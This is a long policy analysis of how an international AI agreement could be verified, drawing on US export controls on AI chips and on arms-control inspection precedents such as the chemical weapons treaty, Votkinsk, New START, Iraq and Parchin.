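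A licence identifies the buyer, the goods and where the buyer will use them. The buyer promises not to resell the goods or use them for forbidden purposes such as weapons work. Exporters keep records and report to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and American officials may visit the buyer to check that the goods are still there. If they find a violation, BIS can revoke the licence or add the buyer to its Entity List, which names companies that need special permission to receive American goods.

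Inspectors can visit only if the buyer's government cooperates. The United States may tighten limits on companies whose governments block the visits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. That gives a government some reason to admit inspectors, although the penalty falls on the company.

BIS measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. This lets BIS add up the performance of different kinds of chips in one unit.

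### Validated end users

Under the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, which dates from 2007, American officials approve a trusted customer once instead of judging every shipment. A committee drawn from several departments, including State and Defense, must agree unanimously to add a customer but can remove one by majority vote. The customer accepts on-site reviews.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the Validated End User programme to data centres. Suppliers could then send eligible chips to a named company at a named address without individual licences, provided the site was not in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Nixon Peabody, *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). According to the Bureau, the conditions could include assurances from the host government, on-site reviews, strict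 physical and digital security, and regular reports.

The authorisation is close to what an AI agreement would need, because the monitoring continues after delivery. But BIS appears to have approved few data centres, if any, before abolishing it in November 2026, so there is almost no record of shipments, inspections or violations under it.

Under the older part of the programme, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan held VEU status for plants in China, which let them import American chipmaking tools. In 2025 BIS announced that this status would end on 31 December. It objected that foreign companies had a privilege their American competitors lacked, but did not accuse the plants of diverting anything. The plants take years to pay for themselves, but they now depend on annual licences. Samsung and SK Hynix received theirs, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026),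 and TSMC announced one for its plant in Nanjing.

In December 2024, BIS also removed several Chinese companies from the programme in the same rule that added other companies to the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*).

### The allocations of the AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to extend conditional access to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion rule, required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and then created exceptions:

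| Buyer | Permission |
|---|---|
| Companies based in the United States or 18 close partners | An exception from licensing for most destinations |
| Buyers in most other countries | Licences within a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s |
| Small buyers in those countries | Up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using the allocation |
| Approved data-centre companies | One "universal" authorisation for sites in many countries, or a "national" one for a single country, with security and reporting duties |

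Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes conditional permission to buy AI chips as metered access to computing power. The chip allocations resembled the chemical weapons treaty's national ceiling on nerve agents, but the United States alone set them for other countries.

The rule was never tested, so nobody can say whether countries would have stayed within their allocations. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of it and a year for some security terms (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In May, days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and several partner governments had protested against the rule.

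BIS did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences for advanced chips. Some of these subsidiaries may already have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), although Trump administration officials dispute that there was ever a gap in the rules.

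### Deals with the Gulf states

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with governments one at a time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Both countries had also promised large investments in the United States, so the chips were part of a wider bargain.

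The figure of 35,000 is a ceiling, not a count of deliveries. Because the detailed terms are not public, outsiders can't check whether the companies have kept to them. Since November 2026, the Emirates have needed licences for advanced chips except in transactions involving only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### H200 sales to China

China is the most relevant case because it is a rival and not a partner. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The exporter has to satisfy a long list of conditions:

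| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The chips perform as described and stay below set limits | An American laboratory with no stake in the sale tests a sample from every shipment |
| China and Macau receive no more than half the computing power of that model sold to American customers | The exporter's sales figures |
| The sale does not delay American orders | The exporter's certificate and supporting data |
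| No military or weapons use, including by remote users | The exporter's confirmation |
| The buyer screens customers who rent the chips | The buyer's description of its procedures |
| BIS knows of any intended remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia | A list from the exporter, using the buyer's information |
| Models trained on rented chips do not go to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | The exporter's verification, through the buyer if necessary |

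Only the chips undergo independent testing. BIS can confirm the other statements by any method it chooses, but the rule does not specify inspections of Chinese data centres. The clause on trained models is the hardest to check, and it is unusual because it is meant to control the product of the computing as well as the machines.

The United States government, whose agency judges the risk of these exports, also profits from each sale. Its plan included a 25 per cent charge, and chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States for testing before going to China. The day before the rule took effect, Trump proclaimed a 25 per cent import duty on similar chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

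Licence applications are normally confidential, but the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish these in November. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Committee suspects that some intermediaries named in the applications are fronts for smuggling.

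The approvals covered December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) notes that all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. The rule forbids sales to military users, so BIS must have used a different test from the Pentagon's to identify them. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

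Under its licence, BYD could train the driving model from the earlier carmaker example, which takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, in about a month on 4,000 chips at least as fast as an H100, running at half speed. The export conditions do not limit the size of a training run, so BYD could also train a general-purpose chatbot, as long as no forbidden user got it.

Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. None had been delivered by May, and in July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approved orders that are still marked "not shipped". Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

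The Chinese government has also limited H200 sales by approving imports case by case. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. But the American rule still presumes that export licenses for Chinese companies' sites abroad will be denied, so it is unclear where those chips could go. Like these sales, a large training run under MIRI's draft would need the consent of both governments. The H200 sales suggest that few runs may be approved if each government has its own reasons to refuse, although Beijing's reasons for limiting imports included support for its own chipmakers.

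### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them, for example by renting them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that its rules did not cover supplying computing power, because the supplier sent the user no goods. It changed this position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November.

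The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of full speed, that many H100s would reach MIRI's Strict Threshold in about 39 days, so a Chinese customer could still do a substantial training run without the data centre needing this licence.

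The condition still applies after delivery. If a data centre later starts to serve such customers, its owner needs a licence for the chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters have to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

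The rule requires no licence for computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos to users. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and someone must file an online report. The same chips could also train a language model, so enforcing the exclusive-use condition depends on monitoring how they are used.

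Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also now need licences because of the risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. These rules are too new for there to be any record of how BIS enforces them.

### Location verification in law

Smuggling is the main known failure of these controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If that is right, smugglers delivered far more chips in those two years than had been delivered under the H200 licences by July 2026. In December 2025, on the same day that Trump announced the legal sales, American prosecutors revealed a smuggling case involving about $160 million worth of H100s and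 H200s (Introl, *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip chips with a mechanism that helps officials detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By mid-November, negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, whose final text they expected to release in December. No American law yet requires location verification for exported AI chips.

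Under the March text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. It could choose among methods that include on-site audits and signals sent by the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which might let an owner move chips before inspectors arrived. The objection is sound, although the Department could make the visits unannounced.

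The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account.

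Tracking a chip would not reveal who rents it. But Malaysia's government plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, which investigators could compare with exporters' records.

### The case that monitored access is workable

Buyers have accepted demanding conditions to get chips they need. Exporters sought permission for 3.4 million chips under a rule that requires information about remote customers, and Gulf companies accepted security and reporting terms. Plants in China operated for years under a programme that gave American officials the right to review them. This is evidence that companies will accept some outside scrutiny of advanced technology.

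The US export controls also show that officials can write precise rules about hardware. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance, an exporter can count how many it has sold, and officials can compare different chips by their total processing performance (TPP). An AI agreement could use the same methods for its ceilings and declarations even if its parties rejected the American policy behind them.

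A supplier can also enforce conditions without using force, by withholding future chips. If a data centre breaks the terms, BIS can stop its next order, and the chips it already has will be outdated within a few years. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Kessler argues that controlled sales also strengthen the American technology industry. If he is right, a seller gains by keeping buyers under the controls, where it has some influence over them, instead of leaving the market to a competitor.

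### The limits of a single seller's system

The US government alone sets the conditions, and it changes them often. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the data-centre authorisation in September 2024 and had abolished it by the end of 2026. It also issued worldwide allocations under one administration and abandoned them under the next. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the latest rule also exposed a split within the government, since BIS said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

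BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule, which it now says always covered some data centres whose main remote users were Chinese companies. It advises firms that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". A company that had relied on BIS's advice about cloud computing would have reason to doubt its next assurance. Governments could agree in a treaty that changes to the terms require notice and do not apply to work already approved.

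In early 2025 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad to check compliance, and they were responsible for every kind of controlled goods. They could visit some data centres, but they could not provide the continuous monitoring of thousands of chips that MIRI's draft would require. BIS therefore relies heavily on exporters and data centres to investigate the customers who pay them.

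Export licensing is least useful as a precedent for reciprocal inspection. American officials may inspect a buyer's site abroad, but the licences give no foreign official the right to enter an American data centre or ask about an American training run. A Chinese company that accepts the terms gets chips in return. If China and the United States limited their own computing, each would have to admit the other's inspectors without receiving any goods, and neither could punish a violation by cutting off supplies the other no longer needed. China's effort to replace Nvidia's chips with its own is already reducing that leverage.

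## Limited inspection of military sites

Unlike export licences, an AI agreement between rivals would require each side to inspect the other, and inspections of military sites would be the hardest to arrange. Inspectors would have to find out whether the chips there are training a forbidden model. The host would want to keep them from learning what the military's permitted models do, how good they are, or how an enemy could attack the site.

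### Military data centres in MIRI's draft

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, governments must declare any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, whoever owns it, including the military. Article VII(5) lets the CTB adjust its monitoring methods according to how likely a facility is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and stricter security rules for those who enter.

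According to the commentary, a data centre that used to train frontier models needs closer monitoring than one that never did. Armies and intelligence agencies may also want no monitoring at all, even of large computers that have nothing to do with AI, but they might accept some if the methods were less intrusive. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might find the difference in treatment unfair.

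According to the same commentary, however, owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to stay off until the technology improved. Article VII(3) requires owners to switch off any chips that the CTB can't verify well enough. For the first few years, then, an army would have to accept foreign inspectors or leave its chips off. The United States and China might avoid that choice, because each can veto the CTB's decisions, apparently including a finding that a site can't be verified.

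Article X deals with suspected violations through challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits begun at another party's request. It sets these terms:

- The request needs credible information about dangerous AI activities, and the Executive Council must approve it by consensus.
- The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Until then, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it.
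- The host and the party that made the request must both accept the inspectors. The CTB keeps lists of approved names for this purpose.
- One party's territory can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year.
- The inspectors tell the Council only what is relevant to the agreement.

Twenty-four hours is probably short enough to stop the host from hiding the hardware. A cluster of 2,000 H100s fills 250 ordinary eight-chip servers, which weigh about 33 tonnes. Two lorries could carry them, but officials at the gate would see the lorries. Data is much easier to hide, because an operator that encrypts its files can make them unreadable in seconds by erasing the key. An inspection the next day would probably find the chips but might not reveal what they had been used for.

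The rule on relevant information also conflicts with the CTB's duty to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If inspectors visited an Indian military site, both countries would receive whatever the inspectors reported to the CTB. Any secrets the inspectors saw there would be protected only if they left them out of their reports.

### Who can stop an inspection

Suppose Chinese intelligence notices new power lines and cooling equipment at an American air base, and China requests a challenge inspection. The Executive Council decides by consensus, and the draft has no rule against members voting on their own cases, so the United States can block the inspection by voting against it. China could do the same for its own sites.

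Korea has no seat on the Council, so it couldn't block a visit to a Korean site. Challenge inspections would therefore be weaker against the two countries that lead the field than against countries that are unlikely to build superintelligence first.

China would still have its satellites and informants. If it concluded from them that the air base was a serious threat, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions" such as sabotage by cyberattack or, as a last resort, a military strike. An inspection could have settled the doubt peacefully, but the veto rules this out in a dispute between the two countries whose conflict would be most dangerous.

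The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite default. Article IX, reproduced in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The treaty's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Council has 41 members, so 31 would have to agree, and one powerful ally could not block an inspection alone.

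MIRI could copy this rule in its draft, but excluding the accuser and the accused from a two-member Council would leave nobody to vote. Every Chinese request to inspect an American site would go ahead, and vice versa. The annual limit of 20 and the fear of a request in return would discourage frivolous demands. Still, each government would have to open whichever buildings its main rival chose, a much greater concession than the draft now requires.

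### Managed access under the chemical treaty

The chemical treaty makes such a concession easier by separating the right to enter a site from the right to see everything in it. Managed access means that inspectors and their hosts negotiate what the inspectors may see, within limits that protect unrelated secrets. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an inspection of an undeclared military base would work as follows:

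1. The accusing government describes its suspicion and identifies the site. The Director-General chooses inspectors who are citizens of neither country, and tells the host the location at least 12 hours before they land.
2. Within 12 hours of their landing, the host starts to record all vehicles leaving the site.
3. Within 24 hours of the landing, the host accepts the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site or proposes a wider one. Within 36 hours, it takes the team there.
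4. The inspectors watch the exits, check departing vehicles, and take samples of air and soil in a strip outside the boundary. If the two sides still disagree about the boundary 72 hours after the team arrives there, the host's version becomes final.
5. The host gives a briefing in which it can point out sensitive areas. The inspectors propose a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to particular rooms. The host must let the team inside the accuser's boundary within 108 hours of its landing.
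6. The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The inspectors then report what they found and how far the host cooperated.

The host could therefore have five days or more between learning the location and admitting the first inspector. Inspectors wait only about 27 hours after landing to enter most declared chemical sites.

Inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or limit the number of buildings the inspectors may choose to enter. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to part of the site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

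Managed access could work well for chemical weapons because the secrets and the evidence are usually in different objects. A laboratory can test a sample for sarin without learning anything about the radar in the next room. In a data centre, the computers hold both. If the host covered the equipment and logged off the machines, as the chemical treaty allows, inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement would lose access to most of the evidence. They would have to rely on other information, such as the number of chips, the cables between them and records of their power use.

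If a base has 100 buildings and inspectors may enter only 20, chosen at random, they have a one-in-five chance of entering the one with a hidden data centre. Large cooling units would improve those odds by helping inspectors identify the building. The treaty also exempts people and private cars leaving the site from inspection. This matters little for tonnes of sarin, but it would let someone carry out a trained model on a small drive. MIRI's draft allows officials to search people, but the host might already have sent a copy over the network.

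### Why no government has requested a challenge inspection

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the chemical treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for less formal missions, including ones to Syria, Britain, Malaysia and Ukraine. The OPCW explains that the treaty's drafters had a different political and security environment in mind.

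A country that accuses another risks revealing how its spies found the site and facing a demand for an inspection in return. If the host uses the five days to remove the evidence, a clean report could help it even though it is guilty. An informal mission at the host's invitation avoids most of these problems, but a government with something to hide is unlikely to invite one.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that governments avoid challenging a violator backed by a great power. This can be only part of the explanation, because under the three-quarters rule Russia alone could not have stopped an inspection in Syria. But Russia could have vetoed any punishment in the UN Security Council, so an accuser might have expected to gain little from proving its case.

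In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. One of the targets was the Barzah research centre near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited it the previous November under a separate arrangement and found no listed chemicals in their samples.

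The earlier history of Barzah also shows how a host can weaken an inspection, though that later visit might seem to support Greengarden's argument. In January 2017 the OPCW gave Syria ten days' notice of its first visit. Syria postponed it for security reasons, and the inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the original notice and didn't inspect every area. Greengarden points out that Syria could have moved any chlorine cylinders before they arrived. A challenge inspection would have had firmer deadlines, but Syria might have ignored them, and the three governments wanted to punish the attack as well as investigate it.

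By the end of May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not told it where inspectors could enter their country, and 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. The agency warns that such gaps could seriously delay an urgent mission.

The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. An AI agreement could rely less on accusations by scheduling regular visits to military data centres. No government would then have to reveal its evidence or insult a rival to get a site inspected.

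### The American national security exclusion

The United States has accepted inspections that other countries can't easily refuse, but has kept the right to refuse them. Article I of its Additional Protocol with the IAEA, which took effect in 2009, excludes any application of the protocol that would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. The United States decides what falls within the exclusion, and the IAEA can't appeal. A separate provision allows managed access, so American officials can restrict a visit or prevent it.

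Countries without nuclear weapons have no such exclusion. They can use managed access to protect secrets, but they must still let the IAEA do what it needs to check for undeclared nuclear material. The difference makes some sense for nuclear technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States have nuclear weapons, so inspectors there don't need to look for material being diverted to weapons. The United States accepted inspections partly to show that being inspected wouldn't put other countries' nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

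An AI agreement that limited both the United States and China would have a different purpose. If it copied the exclusion, each government could exempt its most important data centre from inspection by calling the work there nationally significant, often truthfully. The result would be close to a blanket military exemption.

The 1998 American law that implements the chemical treaty goes further than the protocol by letting the president deny a challenge inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty itself gives the host no right to refuse one, as the OPCW notes. No president has used this power because nobody has requested a challenge inspection. The law suggests that Congress might add a similar exception when implementing an AI agreement, even if the negotiators had left it out.

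### Votkinsk: monitoring a factory from its gate

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at sensitive military sites when the terms were narrow and the same for both. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20 and continued to assemble the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage.

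The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and monitor anything leaving it that was large enough to contain an SS-20. They could weigh and measure vehicles, and in some cases X-ray the cargo. Up to eight times a year, they could have a missile canister opened. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the factory. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile.

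The arrangement lasted the full 13 years that the treaty allowed, from 1988 to 2001, and the inspectors did not find a banned missile leaving Votkinsk. The two sides had at least one serious dispute, over how to use the X-ray machine, and in March 1990 Soviet officials sent several missiles out without letting the Americans X-ray them. They settled the matter within weeks. Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under another arms treaty.

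Monitoring the factory gate worked because missiles were too large to leave any other way. Inspectors only had to confirm that an SS-25 was not an SS-20, without seeing how the Soviets built it. Inspectors could similarly count chips as they enter a data centre. But a trained model can leave over a network or on a small storage device, and a data centre can do prohibited work without anything unusual passing through its entrance.

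Inspectors at Votkinsk also could not see what other factories produced. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile that another manufacturer had developed. Portal monitoring under the treaty had already ended, but even a permanent team at Votkinsk would not have seen the missile.

### Counting covered warheads

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, let inspectors get much closer to the weapons. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, counting each bomber as one, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the host told them how many warheads each missile was supposed to carry. They then chose one missile, and the host opened its front section, keeping a cover over each warhead. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the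 total with the number the host had declared.

Under New START, covers hid the warheads' design from inspectors. If the host said an object was not a nuclear weapon, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector, which would reveal radiation but little else. Under an earlier treaty, American officials had complained that some Russian covers made it hard to tell how many warheads were underneath, so New START required covers that did not interfere with the count.

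The two countries carried out 328 inspections under the treaty before they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The inspections worked without either country exposing its warhead designs, and the technical method did not cause their end, but either government could stop them by refusing to allow them.

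Inspectors could count closed computer cabinets in much the same way, perhaps opening a few at random to check the number of chips. This would work very well for a limit on hardware, but less well for a limit on training, because identical cabinets can run different programs. Warhead inspections don't have this problem, since inspectors only need to count the warheads.

### Iraq's presidential sites

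The inspections of Iraqi palaces in 1998 took place on much worse terms. Iraq had refused to let UN weapons inspectors enter eight "presidential sites", which contained about a thousand buildings. The inspectors suspected that some of the buildings held documents or weapons materials. The United States and Britain threatened to bomb Iraq.

On 23 February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed an agreement in Baghdad that let inspectors enter the eight sites as part of a special group, accompanied by senior diplomats whom Annan appointed. The inspectors had to respect Iraq's concerns about its national security, sovereignty and dignity. Iraq again promised immediate and unrestricted access everywhere else.

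The group visited all eight sites between 26 March and early April. It found no prohibited material, but many buildings had no furniture, files or computers. Iraqi officials said they had cleared the sites because they feared an American attack. They had a month between the agreement and the first visit, which was enough time to clear the sites for that reason or to hide prohibited material.

Iraq and the inspectors then disagreed about whether later visits could follow similar terms. That autumn Iraq stopped cooperating altogether. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. Investigators found no banned stockpiles in Iraq after 2003, so there had probably been little to find in the palaces, except perhaps records.

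The diplomats' presence made entry possible and may have prevented a war that spring. But the results were unconvincing, because the inspectors could not show what had been in the empty rooms. Iraq also had good reason to fear spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Any government asked to open a military data centre would remember that case.

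### Parchin and the 24-day procedure

A similar dispute arose over a single building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there to test explosives for a nuclear weapon. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005 and found nothing suspicious. Iran had let them choose which buildings to enter, but they had not known about this one. In early 2012 the agency asked to see it and Iran refused. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and laying asphalt.

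Iran finally agreed to limited access in July 2015, in a separate arrangement made alongside the nuclear deal. Iranian staff took the dust samples while the IAEA monitored them, and the agency then analysed the samples. The terms were confidential, but the agency said its procedures protected the integrity of the samples. On 20 September its Director General, Yukiya Amano, and its head of safeguards entered the building and found it empty.

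The IAEA reported in December that the samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove that anyone had used nuclear material there. The available evidence did not support Iran's claim that it had used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The agency also said that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. Later that month its governing board closed the investigation into Iran's past weapons work.

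Critics see Parchin as a failure of limited inspection because Iran delayed for more than three years, altered the site, took its own samples and faced few consequences. They argue that the agreement encouraged other governments to demand the same treatment. Documents that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 reportedly included photographs of the chamber inside the building. If so, Iran had removed the most important evidence before the inspectors arrived.

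Supporters point out that even this narrow access produced useful evidence, since the samples and the inspection weakened Iran's account despite the years of alterations. The IAEA could also watch the sampling without its inspectors moving freely around a military complex. Closing an investigation into work that had mostly ended by 2003 let the parties put new limits on Iran's current programme, which was arguably more important.

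Both readings are partly right, because the visit produced some information about the past but set a bad example for future disputes. Parchin is a poor model for AI inspections mainly because computers retain so little evidence. Uranium particles can survive cleaning for years, but an operator who removes the drives and replaces the chips may leave nothing that shows which model they trained.

The nuclear deal itself contained a faster procedure for suspicious sites. If Iran's explanations did not satisfy the IAEA, the agency could request access and give its reasons. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide, by consensus or by a vote of five of its eight members, what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days.

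The majority vote was an improvement on the access Iran gave at Parchin. But the 24 days began only after the agency had asked for an explanation and found it inadequate, so Iran would have had more than 24 days to prepare. The published record does not show that any dispute reached a vote. A 24-day process would be too slow for computing. A thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of full speed could reach the Strict Threshold in 29 days, so most of a forbidden run could take place while officials argued about access.

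### Patterns across 33 treaties

Votkinsk and Parchin might be unusual, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues made a broader comparison, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to compare 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They looked at whether members inspected each other or used an international organisation.

In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In treaties with more members, international organisations provided the inspectors in 47 per cent. This is probably because two countries can arrange mutual visits, but a hundred would find it very hard. An international secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

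International inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties themselves. But only two-country treaties contained promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar equipment (ten in the database) or not to conceal things from them (seven).

MIRI's draft combines these models. American and Chinese inspectors would check each other's sites, an international body would coordinate them, and all members would promise not to obstruct satellites or hide activities from them. This combination would be new. The data can't show whether it would work, because it covers the treaties' provisions, not how many violations were detected. Many of the two-country treaties were also between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, so the pattern may reflect those governments as much as treaties in general.

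Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that reluctance to accuse does not prevent one. No government would have to request the inspection, and none could veto it. False alarms would make this difficult. If monitors checked 500 data centres once a day and were wrong 1 per cent of the time, they would raise about 1,800 false alarms a year, while MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections per country. An alarm would therefore have to lead to a quick explanation and a second measurement before any visit.

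### Options for classified data centres

The past cases suggest four ways to inspect an army's computing without opening the whole base. Each protects different secrets and misses different violations.

An army could keep its large AI clusters in a separate building, away from command rooms, weapons and other computers. Article V of MIRI's draft already calls for members to avoid keeping AI chips with unrelated computer hardware. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in the START I treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites so that inspectors would not confuse the two. Soldiers could use the chips over an encrypted connection, and inspectors could visit the building without walking through the base.

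Separation would protect the rest of the base but not the work done on the chips. Inspectors would also miss any cluster the army had left in another building, and separation could not cover chips that have to travel in ships or aircraft. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that other countries could easily watch and disable chips in a few known buildings, but a defence ministry would see that as a reason to spread them out.

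**Measuring from outside.** Inspectors could put meters on the power and network cables where they enter the site, and measure the heat leaving it. This is the nearest equivalent to the gate at Votkinsk. The host could keep foreign inspectors out of the building, and neither side would need to open a computer. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring would give useful clues, but that reasonable assurance would also need cameras, devices on the chips, or people inside.

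A thousand H100s with their servers and cooling use about 1.4 megawatts, while a large military base may use tens of megawatts. Monitoring the base's power use could therefore miss a forbidden cluster of that size, especially if the cluster had its own generator. Monitoring would work far better at a separate building where almost all the electricity goes to the chips, but even there it would not show what a model was learning. It might also reveal something the host wanted to hide, since a rival that saw a sudden rise in an army's computer use might guess that the army was planning an operation.

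A sealed device inside the data centre could examine the chips' work and report only whether that work complied with the agreement. American, Russian and IAEA experts developed a similar idea for nuclear material between 1996 and 2002. Their prototype measured a closed container and used lights to show whether it held more than an agreed amount of plutonium. The governments never put it into regular use.

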